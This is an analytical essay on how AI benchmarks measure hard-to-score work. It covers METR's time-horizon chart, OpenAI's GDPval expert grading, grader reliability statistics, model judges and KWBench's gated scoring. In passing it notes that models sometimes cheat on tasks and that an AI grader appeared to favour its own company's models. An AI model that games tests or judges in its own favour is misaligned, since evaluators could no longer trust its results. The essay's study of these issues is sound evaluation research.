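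If that pace continues, a 27-hour horizon will grow to a working month of 167 hours in nine or ten months. Kwa's extrapolation from the older trend had put that point in 2030. So if auto-scored tasks represent work in general, AI will soon be able to do most of it.

METR also wanted to know how models perform on work without checkable answers. It had already seen signs of a difference between this and checkable work in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried before could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, where it had to frame the problem itself, it made poor choices about which measures of success to concentrate on and which information to put first. In its September assessment of the next version, METR (2026) included an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a benchmark of conceptual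 argument.

The November update included two tasks of this sort. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is close to problem finding because METR supplied only the general purpose, and the models had to decide which ability was worth measuring, what task would reveal it and what should count as success.

Press accounts differ on whether any of the designs was useful. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of them useful. The accounts may differ partly because people mean different things by "useful". One researcher might call an evaluation that needs a week of repairs borderline while another calls it useless, and a yes or no answer would hide that difference. Either way,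 the result is far below what models achieved on the coding tasks.

METR's researchers were well placed to judge, since they design evaluations and would be the ones to use them. They also share an employer and probably some tastes, so they could reject a design that another organisation would have welcomed. The score would not show whether a rejected evaluation measures nothing or measures something METR doesn't care about. Mixing in designs by people, without names, would help. If METR's staff also reject most of their colleagues' early ideas, a run of rejections is weaker evidence that AI models design evaluations badly.

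In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. They had less framing to do, because the arguments were already written, but they had to judge the quality of each one without a set procedure.

To say that people did better than models at scoring, a tester needs a standard for a correct score, and in philosophy that standard usually comes from other people's opinions. It isn't arbitrary, because philosophers who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that an argument for it is flawed. But a model would lose marks if its score reflected a real flaw that everyone else had missed.

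The result matters for evaluation because testers most need model judges for work that has no answer key, where the alternative is expert graders, who are slow and expensive. If models are worse than people at telling good arguments from bad ones, their grades are least trustworthy on this kind of work.

Models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks as well, so the November results don't show a fixed limit. Newsroom America suggests, plausibly, that models lag on these tasks because reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, it may take a year to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

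### A search for the features that make tasks hard for models

If models lag on judgement, we might expect them to score lower on the more open-ended tasks in METR's main suite than the length of those tasks predicts. Another analysis in 2026 found almost no sign of this.

The researcher, who had METR's task data, placed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, inside each task's environment and asked it to grade the task on about 25 features. Most were yes-or-no questions. Could an agent cheaply check its own score? Could it improve by small steps? Could it succeed using only approaches it already knew, or did it need a new idea? The analysis then compared each feature with this quantity, averaged over four models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

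unexplained success = actual success rate − success rate predicted from the task's length

If the curve predicts a 60 per cent success rate on a two-hour task and a model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, its unexplained success is −20 percentage points.

The researcher had named three features in advance as the most promising. All three had small effects, and one effect was in the opposite direction from what was predicted. Among the other features, only the one about known approaches stood out, and it barely reached statistical significance on one of three measures. The researcher called this mostly a null result, but still thought that models are much stronger at some kinds of task than at others, and blamed the data and the method for much of the failure to show this.

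A suite like METR's could miss a real effect because its tasks don't differ in the ways a comparison would need. A program scores every task, and none of the goals is in dispute, so the suite can't show what happens when a task has no definite test or its goal is disputed.

Even a feature that does vary may be too rare to study. Suppose that 95 of 100 tasks have a clear specification and 5 don't, and that success on a single task typically strays 30 percentage points from the fitted curve. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is then

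1.96 × 30 × √(1/95 + 1/5) ≈ 27 percentage points

so vague specifications could cost models 20 points and the analysis would probably miss it.

Correcting for task length can also hide the effect it is supposed to expose. Suppose vague instructions turn a one-hour task into a two-hour task for people, and make models fail as often as they do on ordinary two-hour tasks. The curve then predicts the models' results correctly, and vagueness seems to make no difference. The analysis can detect that a feature makes tasks harder for models only if it lowers their success rate by more than the extra human time predicts.

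The data are also noisy, because some human times are guesses and a model that cheats on a task scores zero even if it could have solved the task honestly. GPT-5.4 graded the tasks without seeing model solutions, which might have shown how much original thought the tasks required. The features also overlap, so their effects are hard to separate.

Kwa and colleagues did find a relationship in the same kind of data, where messiness explained about a quarter of the variation. They added 16 factors together, which tends to average out errors in the individual ratings, and they studied much weaker models, so the two analyses are compatible. The newer one is a good reason to be wary of simple explanations of what makes software tasks hard for models, but it has little bearing on the high street because the suite contains no tasks like it.

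Comparing suites may reveal more than comparing tasks within one suite. METR has suggested two reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on the time-horizon tasks. MirrorCode gives agents a precise specification they can check, and AI companies may already train on similar tasks. A comparison of average scores can't separate these explanations.

### METR's replies to its critics

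People often use the chart to make claims about work in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing screenshots of it and implying that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Critics object that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support such claims.

METR agrees with much of this. In its FAQ, it calls its tasks much "cleaner" than economically valuable labour and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and produce results that no program can score. Kwa adds that horizons vary enormously by domain. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen, and he put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

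Kwa also points out that a 50 per cent chance of success is too low for some work. If a mistake would be serious and hard to notice, a task may not be worth handing to a model until it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no errors in their scoring. He also notes that people usually work together on projects that take months or years. METR's suite has no tasks that involve working back and forth with a person, so its results can't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do such a project alone or would need a manager.

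METR defends the trend in time horizons. Kwa and colleagues argued that a constant-factor error in the horizons changes the forecast less than people expect. Because horizons double about every seven months, overestimating them by a factor of two makes the forecast date of any milestone only about seven months too early. On this view, unrealistic tasks are tolerable as long as ability on real work grows at the same rate.

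Naam (2026) disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing projections based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The projections were extrapolations from another index of model ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion and not from METR's tasks.

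A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would trail the chart by about 18 months. That makes the gap a much weaker objection than it first appears. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. If that continues, METR's defence of the trend fails for research work, and the delay will keep growing. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and the mix of jobs employees give to AI may have changed over the same period.

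On the other side, METR found in 2025 that progress was similarly fast on cleaner and messier tasks, but no task in that comparison scored more than half the maximum for messiness. Neither set of figures shows how fast models are improving at deciding what to work on. METR could find out by giving the evaluation-design task to each new generation of models and having its staff score old and new designs together, without knowing which model produced them.

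## GDPval and the grading of professional work that has no answer key

METR had its own researchers score the evaluation designs because no program could. OpenAI had already built a much larger benchmark on expert judgement, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). *GDPval* gave AI models work from lawyers, nurses, journalists and other professionals, and people in the same occupations judged whether the results were as good as a human's. Much of this work has no single right answer, since two lawyers can write quite different memos about one contract and both do the job well.

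### Choosing occupations and writing tasks

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 per cent of US GDP, and within each they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each occupation's activities as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60 per cent of its activities were digital, after weighting for frequency, importance and relevance. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

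Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP, because AI affects the economy so unevenly. Their benchmark omits government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, where they expect the most capable models to matter most. Both ways of choosing domains suit their purposes, but neither was meant to find the occupations in which people spend the most effort deciding what to work on.

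Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the document, spreadsheet, drawing or recording that a professional produced. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

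Reviewers checked each task about five times. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the context provided. Graders later rated 89 per cent of the tasks as well specified. These checks are sensible, but they remove most of the work of framing the problem. A council officer could turn "summarise this survey of empty shops in ten slides for Thursday's committee" into a good GDPval task. "Do something about the high street" would fail the review, because another officer would need to know what the council wanted.

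### Comparing deliverables blind

A grader from the relevant occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human. For the main results, each model completed each of the 220 published tasks three times, and three people graded each deliverable, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

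The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style alone, since changing it would have changed the work.

They scored each verdict *H* as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work,

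agreement = average of (1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|)

so two people who pick the same deliverable score 1 and two who pick opposite ones score 0. Human experts agreed 71 per cent of the time on this measure. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time.

The five-point difference is larger than it looks, because two graders who ignored the work and tossed coins would agree half the time. The experts exceeded that rate by 21 points and the automated grader by only 16. Chance agreement is higher for a weak model. GPT-4o beat the human deliverable in 12.5 per cent of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each chose its work at random one time in eight would agree in 0.125² + 0.875² = 78 per cent of cases. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, but it is less impressive than it looks because chance agreement is also higher for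 them.

Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. In 23 per cent of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's version was better. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 per cent that were "catastrophic". In most of the rest, the expert judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's.

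Without an answer key, somebody also has to check the work before using it. Professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the published tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a person at producing a deliverable, and it won 39 per cent of the time. If a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when the model loses, the expected time is

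4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. Even a model that always won would save less than three quarters of the time unless reviewing became quicker.

### Scores in late 2026

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the original results. Graders preferred its work or called a tie in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Models soon passed 50 per cent, and the best reached roughly 74 per cent.

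Testers have since adapted the benchmark or moved to others. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, made a version called GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so the older model should win about 56 per cent of comparisons between them. Astra took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45, so its lower score may reflect less work rather than less ability. Elo ratings compare models with one another and don't by themselves show whether any of them matches a professional.

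In its October update, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GDPval-AA from its main index and kept AA-Briefcase, its own benchmark of professional work. *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 91 AA-Briefcase tasks in four scenarios, graded with a rubric for task success and comparisons of analysis and presentation. When it added the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the scenarios as projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files. A model therefore has to find the relevant material in a large collection, but Artificial Analysis still defines each task.

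Models look weaker when they have to gather context in a real workplace. The research organisation Epoch AI tried giving them its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the verdict as "not yet". Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the rubric. When Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

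A rubric score of 65 per cent and a win rate of 74 per cent are different measures, and one small employer may have unusual standards. Still, the newer models did worse against Epoch's standard than GDPval's results would suggest, plausibly because they needed to gather context.

### Giving the model less context

OpenAI had seen a similar effect in 2025, when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, on average. The short versions left out details such as where to find figures in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. Human graders scored GPT-5's work lower on these prompts and found that the model struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment tested only GPT-5, on an early version of the tasks.

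The GDPval paper acknowledges that its main benchmark omits parts of professional work. The benchmark specifies each task precisely and gives the model one attempt, while people at work often have to find out what they should be doing. The model also can't ask the client a question, or show a draft and revise it. The designers Goel studied did much of their work in such exchanges, where they also talked clients out of some requirements.

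The short prompts test part of this ability. The experiment removed three kinds of information together: how to approach the problem, where to find figures in a spreadsheet, and which format was preferred. Only the first is a question of framing. The second is a missing fact, and the third may be impossible to guess, so the lower score doesn't show which omission caused it. Other tests remove one kind of information at a time. El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that if the instructions omit something the grader later requires, the test measures guesses about the grader.

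The professionals who produced the human deliverables in GDPval knew the context. Professionals working from the short prompts might do worse too, so a tester would need to measure their performance as well to find out whether GPT-5 handles ambiguity badly.

GDPval may penalise models for framing a problem well. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they failed to follow instructions. Usually this was a real fault, such as ignoring the reference data or never producing the promised file. But suppose a council officer asks for ten slides on empty shops, and the model sends three and argues in a note that the council should look at wages first. A grader could reasonably prefer ten polished slides, even if following the note's advice would have saved the council from a bad policy.

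### Amabile's consensual assessment technique

Psychologists had faced the same grading problem with creative work. In *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982), Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, in which people make something, such as a paper collage or a short poem, and experts rate how creative it is without being given a definition of creativity. She defined a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is.

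The technique sets conditions for the task. It must lead to a product that the judges can see or read, leave room for a variety of responses, and not depend heavily on a special skill such as drawing, which would hide differences in creativity. The judging has conditions too:

- The judges have experience in the field.
- They work independently, and the researcher neither trains them to agree nor gives them criteria.
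- They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and attractiveness.
- They rate the products against one another, and not against an ideal.
- Each judge sees the products in a different random order.

The researcher then checks how closely the judges agree, and whether their ratings for "creative" are distinct from their ratings for "neat" or "pretty". The panels that rated the Chicago art students' drawings and the Dutch litter bins used much the same method.

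Like this technique, GDPval has experienced judges compare pieces of work by their own standards, but it asks for skilled work to a precise brief and bases its main score on a single overall preference. The graders' written reasons show why separate ratings matter. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, so which model came first depended partly on how much weight the graders gave each quality.

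Amabile argued that the method needs no validation beyond agreement among suitable judges, because creativity is whatever such judges recognise as creative. That position is defensible for collages but much harder to defend for a tax return or a nursing plan, where every judge could admire a document that contains a dangerous error.

### How many judges a panel needs

The formula that gave a reliability of 0.69 for the five judges of the Chicago drawings comes from Charles Spearman and William Brown, who published it separately in 1910.

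Suppose each grade is the work's quality plus a random error peculiar to the judge. Set the total variance of one judge's grades to 1, and let *r* be the share that comes from quality. This is also the correlation we would expect between two judges. The remaining 1 − *r* is error. Averaging *k* judges leaves the quality part alone but divides the error variance by *k*, so the panel's reliability is

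*r_k* = *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*) = *k r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

If two judges' scores correlate at 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 for the average of three judges and 4.5 ÷ 5 = 0.9 for the average of nine. The first few extra judges help most, since going from three to nine costs three times as much and adds less reliability than going from one to three.

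GDPval's 71 per cent is a rate of agreement, so it can't go straight into the formula. As a rough guide, if there were no ties and the model and the human each won half the time, an agreement rate *a* would correspond to a correlation of 2*a* − 1, or 0.42. Three graders would then have a reliability of

(3 × 0.42) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.42) = 0.68

Reaching 0.9 would take 13 graders. At 109 minutes each, they would spend nearly 24 hours judging one deliverable, over three times as long as a professional needs to do the task. OpenAI can use fewer graders because it averages results across 220 tasks, which cancels out much of the error in single verdicts. A tester who wants to know whether a model handled one particular situation well can't average across tasks.

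### Agreement on the wrong thing

The formula assumes that judges' errors are independent. If the judges share a bias, adding more of them won't remove it and will make them look more reliable than they are.

Suppose 40 per cent of the variance in one judge's grades comes from the quality of the work, 20 per cent from a liking for neat layout that all the judges share, and 40 per cent from individual error. Suppose also that neat work is no better or worse than untidy work. Two judges will correlate at 0.6, because they share both the quality and the liking. For six judges, the formula gives

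(6 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 0.9

which most testers would be delighted with. But the variance of the panel's average is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, and quality accounts for only 0.4 of that, or 60 per cent. With an unlimited number of judges the reliability would approach 1, and the share due to quality would never pass two thirds.

Layout affected GDPval's results. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long extra prompt with instructions to turn its documents into images, look for cut-off text, avoid odd characters and check its files before submitting. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain is surely deserved, since more than half of its PDFs had contained black squares, which no client would want. But the gain also shows that GDPval measures presentation along with professional judgement.

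Evidence from outside the panel can help settle how much the score means. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares gains on GDPval with business customers' use of models. Frontier models' share of use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the benchmark. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments.

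This is weak support. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation, and with only 19 departments the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. People may also use a model more because it is new or because their employer pays for it. The study does at least check GDPval against something other than graders' opinions, which is rare for benchmarks of this kind. But it can't show that GDPval tests framing, since customers may use a model heavily for tasks they have already framed.

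### When judges disagree for good reasons

The Spearman-Brown formula treats every disagreement between judges as error. That makes sense if all the judges are trying to measure the same thing, but they may have framed an ill-structured problem differently.

Suppose traders give a plan for the high street 9 out of 10 because it fills the empty units, and residents give it 3 because the new tenants would be vape shops. A panel of eight traders and two residents would give an average of 7.8, and a panel of two traders and eight residents would give 4.2. Enlarging either panel in the same proportions would make its average more stable but wouldn't bring the two averages closer. An even panel's average of 6, reported alone, would be worse still, because it would look the same as the score for a plan that everyone found mediocre.

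A tester can check whether such a gap is noise by asking the same people to grade the same plan again some weeks later, when they have forgotten their marks. If one trader gives 9 and then 5, the grades are erratic. But if the traders stay near 9 and the residents near 3, the gap is stable, and the tester should find out whether different goals or different knowledge cause it. Graders' written reasons help with this. Patwardhan and colleagues used the detailed reasons from GDPval's graders to classify why models won and lost, but the same reasons could show which graders had read a request differently.

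Some graders disagree because they are tired, careless or wrong about the facts. If 23 per cent of experts reverse a colleague's verdict on a GPT-5 deliverable, probably only some of them have a defensible alternative view of the task. Treating every split verdict as a difference in how experts frame the task would make it too easy to excuse the noise in a poor benchmark.

### Model judges

El Filali and Bedar observe that, in practice, expert judgements serve mainly to calibrate or check cheaper measures. They also point out that a model judge adds its own biases and failings to the evaluation. Human preferences are also an unreliable standard, since people may favour long or assertive answers over accurate ones.

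OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed less with experts when it judged work by capable OpenAI models, a bias that would be hard to spot from the average. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Part of the drop may occur because strong work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, but the gap between the automated grader's agreement with human graders and their agreement with one another was smaller for other companies' models. Whatever the cause, the lower agreement is a problem for a company that uses its own model to compare itself with competitors. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts, and it excluded 12 of the 220 published tasks from automated grading because the grader lacked internet access, some programming languages and other tools.

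Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve this, because repeats average out random variation but not the judge's preferences. Using judges from different companies is better, but models trained on similar text may also share preferences. In the neat-layout example, six such judges could agree closely and all be wrong.

### IBM's analysis of ill-defined tasks

IBM's Zhou and Shbita examined how scores go wrong on two kinds of task they call ill-defined: following complicated instructions and turning a written description into a diagram.

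They found that small changes in wording can affect scores more than the judge's randomness does. On ComplexBench, rerunning the judge shifted scores by up to 2 per cent, while switching between the English and Chinese versions shifted them by 2 to 4 per cent. They also cite research by Dong and colleagues, in which scores on IFEval fell by up to 61.8 per cent when the instructions were reworded or reordered. IFEval uses fixed rules instead of a model judge, so no judge could have caused the drop. The tested models had apparently learned to handle familiar phrasings better than they had learned to follow the instructions themselves. If a model's score depends that much on phrasing, a tester can infer little about how well it understood the problem from its success with one wording of a brief.

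The rules can also pass an answer that doesn't do the task. In one IFEval item, the model must write a story that includes some conversation and uses the letter "i" no more than twice. The scorer checks only the letter count, so a one-character answer passes. ComplexBench has a different problem. In one of its prompts, the model must discuss classic Chinese novels, but reply "I am still learning about this question" if asked about other books. A model that gives this reply to a question about the classics loses marks, and the score doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge or misread the instruction.

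The diagram task shows how a total can hide a trade-off. The models had to produce sequence diagrams, which show the order in which parts of a system send messages to one another. Two model judges scored each diagram on several criteria, including syntax, logic and completeness, and the overall score weighted all criteria equally. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the logic score of Llama 3.1, a small Meta model, from 67.71 to 80.58 and that of IBM's own Granite 3.3 from 58.90 to 73.90, but it lowered both models' overall scores.

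With equal weights, this can happen only if the other criteria together lost more points than logic gained (12.87 for Llama and 15 for Granite). A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the examples had done harm, but someone who mainly needed the messages in the right order might be pleased with them. The same applies to a rubric for the high street, where a plan could gain on originality and lose on cost, and the total would depend on a trade-off between the two that nobody had discussed.

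Zhou and Shbita propose remedies for each of these faults. They say designers should state what a benchmark measures and excludes, include reworded and reordered versions of each prompt, and report a separate score for each criterion. Programs should check anything with a definite answer, such as syntax or length, and a model judge should assess only the narrower questions of meaning. Designers should also publish the judge's exact prompt, version and settings, report how far different judges agree, and give confidence intervals.

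Most of this requires few resources, and all of it would make GDPval-style scores easier to interpret. Separate scores don't settle how to treat a failure that ruins the whole piece of work. A total can let good formatting compensate for a fatal mistake, so some benchmarks let failure on certain criteria override the rest of the score. According to Artificial Analysis, the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 gives a score of zero for failing any blocking check. KWBench uses a gated rubric for professional work.

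The remedies work best when the designer already knows what a good answer contains. A program can check that a plan has a budget, and a model judge can check that it mentions residents, but a plan gets no credit for noticing that the council asked the wrong question unless somebody wrote a criterion for that. The reworded prompts could help more with framing than IBM's examples suggest. A tester could describe the same high street once as a problem of empty shops and once as a problem of low incomes, supply identical facts, and see whether the model recommends the same thing. If its recommendation changes to match the description, the model has accepted the framing it was given, even if experts rate both plans highly.

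## KWBench and recognising what kind of problem a situation presents

GDPval's tasks specify what the model should produce, and graders judge how well it does so. KWBench (Knowledge Work Bench), released in April 2026, also requires ordinary products such as a plan, an email or a recommendation. But in many of its tasks, the obvious way to carry out the request leads to a bad outcome, and the model has to notice this from the documents. KWBench calls this ability unprompted problem recognition. It is a narrow part of framing, because the benchmark's author has already decided what the model should recognise.

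### Six patterns from game theory

KWBench's 223 tasks come from people who work in acquisitions, contract negotiation, clinical pharmacy, fraud analysis and other fields. The model gets raw documents and a request, with no hint about the type of problem. KWBench bases its tasks on six patterns from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people choose. Sorting by pattern makes more sense here than sorting by industry, since the same conflict of interest can occur in a sales team and a pharmacy.

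| Pattern | What it means | Example from KWBench |
|---|---|---|
| Principal–agent conflict | Someone acting on your behalf has different interests | A sales executive who beats the quota by 14 per cent every quarter presents 50 pages of bad market news to justify a flat target |
| Signalling | Actions reveal what people know or want | Three senior contacts praise a job candidate, but two current colleagues never answer requests for a reference |
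| Mechanism design failure | The rules reward the wrong behaviour | A company pays developers for finding bugs, and most of the bugs turn up in the finder's own code |
| Strategic omission | Someone leaves information out on purpose | A company that is for sale shows buyers a suspiciously flawless set of records |
| Coalitional dynamics | People can combine to outvote others | Founders who own 52 per cent of a start-up hold only two of its five board seats, and one seat is empty |
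| Strategic interdependence | One party's result changes the situation for the rest | A football team is certain to be relegated, but a win would create a three-way tie and change which rival survives |

The documents state the important facts but don't mark them as important. In one task, a company wants to know why its customers are leaving, and 80 per cent of those who answered a survey complained about prices. Elsewhere, the documents show that the response rate has fallen from 80 to 15 per cent, and that 68 per cent of the lost customers left without giving any sign of trouble. No single line shows that the price explanation is weak, so the task tests whether the model can combine the facts as well as read them.

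The author interviewed experts about what they would notice first and which mistakes they would expect, and recorded an average of 12.2 signals and 8.3 predicted errors per task. The author writes the scoring criteria from these notes and never includes the notes in the model's input.

### A performance plan for an engineer who might sue

In one task, the model plays the manager of a senior engineer who is technically strong but destructive to morale. Human resources has approved a performance improvement plan, a document that sets goals for an employee whose work or conduct is unsatisfactory. The model has to review the case file and draft the goals.

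The file lists six incidents over four months, including public criticism of colleagues in a chat channel with 147 members. Three engineers have quit or transferred in the past year because of him. He is the only person maintaining three critical systems, and their documentation is thin, outdated or missing. After a previous employer dismissed him in 2020, he sued for wrongful termination and settled out of court. He recently said, "My last company tried to push me out too." Human resources wants specific, measurable goals and notes that the legal department will review the plan.

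The author's reading is that the engineer is building a legal case, so the plan has to work as evidence in a lawsuit. To write the criteria, the author took each usual element of such a plan and asked what the engineer would argue in court if the manager wrote it in the conventional way. This produced five mandatory criteria:

| Mandatory criterion | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Every goal depends only on the engineer's own actions | He argues that colleagues refused to cooperate |
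| He clearly either meets or misses each goal | He argues that the standard was vague or biased |
| Documenting the critical systems is a main goal | He keeps his leverage as the only person who understands them |
| The response acknowledges the risk of a lawsuit and the need for a defensible record | His lawyer picks apart a plan written as a coaching tool |
| No goal relies on feedback from peers or the manager's subjective opinion | He argues that people conspired against him |

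All 16 models tested scored zero. They set goals such as taking part constructively in code reviews or communicating professionally, and they treated the old lawsuit as background.

### The scoring rule

Each task also has "good-to-have" criteria, which reward depth, and "ideal" criteria, which reward the touches an experienced practitioner would add. There are usually five criteria of each kind. If *g* and *i* are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that a response meets, then

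score = 0 if the response fails any mandatory criterion

score = 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i* otherwise

Suppose one model writes a polished plan for the engineer, with weekly check-ins and tactful wording for the first meeting, but includes a goal about code reviews that depends on his colleagues. It meets four of the five mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have ones and three of the ideal ones. Its score is 0. If the mandatory criteria earned marks in proportion, it would be

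0.40 × 4/5 + 0.35 × 4/5 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.75

Another model writes a blunt plan that meets all five mandatory criteria, one good-to-have criterion and no ideal ones. Its score is 0.40 + 0.35 × 1/5 = 0.47, so the gate reverses the ranking of the two plans. The author defends this by pointing out that a plaintiff needs only one opening.

The judge is Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model and one of the 16 tested. It receives the response and one criterion at a time and outputs pass or fail.

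### What the models scored

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing the gate on 61 of the 219 tasks it completed, or 27.9 per cent. GPT-5.4 passed 21.1 per cent, and the top eight models averaged 17.8 per cent. Extra reasoning didn't obviously help, since GPT-5.4 passed only 12.8 per cent at its highest reasoning setting.

The three leading models averaged about 83 per cent on the tasks they passed. Opus 4.6 still met roughly 60 per cent of the good-to-have criteria on the tasks it failed, and GPT-5.4 met 55 per cent on those it failed. The author concludes that models do similarly good work once they recognise the problem, and that their failures are mostly competent answers to the wrong question.

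The 83 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because every passing answer starts with 0.40. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.826 on its passes, so it earned (0.826 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60, or 71 per cent, of the remaining marks. The starting 0.40 also narrows the gaps between models. The twelve best models' averages range from 71.7 to 84.1 per cent, while their shares of the remaining marks range from 53 to 74 per cent.

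The author also gives pass rates by type of task, and these are hard to square with the totals. They are 64 per cent for 33 tasks on judgement under pressure, 50 to 75 per cent for categories covering 105 tasks of ordinary professional work, and 0 to 39 per cent for categories covering 85 tasks of game-theoretic recognition. Even if the models had failed all 85 recognition tasks, the overall rate would be at least

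(0.64 × 33 + 0.50 × 105) ÷ 223 = 33 per cent

which is higher than any model scored. The figures make sense if a task counts as passed when at least one of the top eight models passed it. Those eight passed 113 different tasks between them, or 50.7 per cent, and the category rates are consistent with a total of that size. (One number still doesn't fit. The author credits Opus 4.6 alone with half the principal–agent tasks, in a category with a rate of 39 per cent, perhaps because the two figures group the tasks differently.) On this reading, the 75 per cent describes eight attempts by different models, with somebody picking out the right one afterwards.

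The gap between recognition tasks and ordinary work remains after this correction, since both rates are calculated the same way. But more than half of the tasks fall outside the recognition categories, so a model's total score reflects both recognition and skill at carrying out work. *Models Solve Different Tasks*, a commentary by KWBench's author, mentions a commodities crisis with no hidden agendas and a writing task with a 12-step process.

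### How much the gate matters

In the task numbered kw_009, Opus 4.6 met five of six mandatory criteria and every other criterion, and scored zero. With marks in proportion it would have scored 0.93. According to the KWBench commentary, Opus 4.6 failed exactly one mandatory criterion on 55 tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so on 77. If the gate allowed one failure, the pass rates would be

Opus 4.6: (61 + 55) ÷ 219 = 53 per cent

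GPT-5.4: (47 + 77) ÷ 223 = 56 per cent

Both rates would be far higher, and GPT-5.4 would come first. The author would reply that the criterion a response misses is often the one that matters. That is probably true of the worst traps, but one mandatory criterion in each task covers easy facts from the file. Missing one of those facts is a different mistake from misreading the situation.

A strict gate also magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of the criteria that a response meets, a response that meets all five will pass only 0.95⁵ = 77 per cent of the time. The author found Opus "too harsh" as a judge, which suggests that the choice of judge affects the results. The paper gives no figures for agreement between judges. The author ran each model three times and reported the best run. Total scores typically varied by 1 to 3 percentage points between runs, and the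 models ranked fourth to ninth are only 2.2 points apart, so their order means little.

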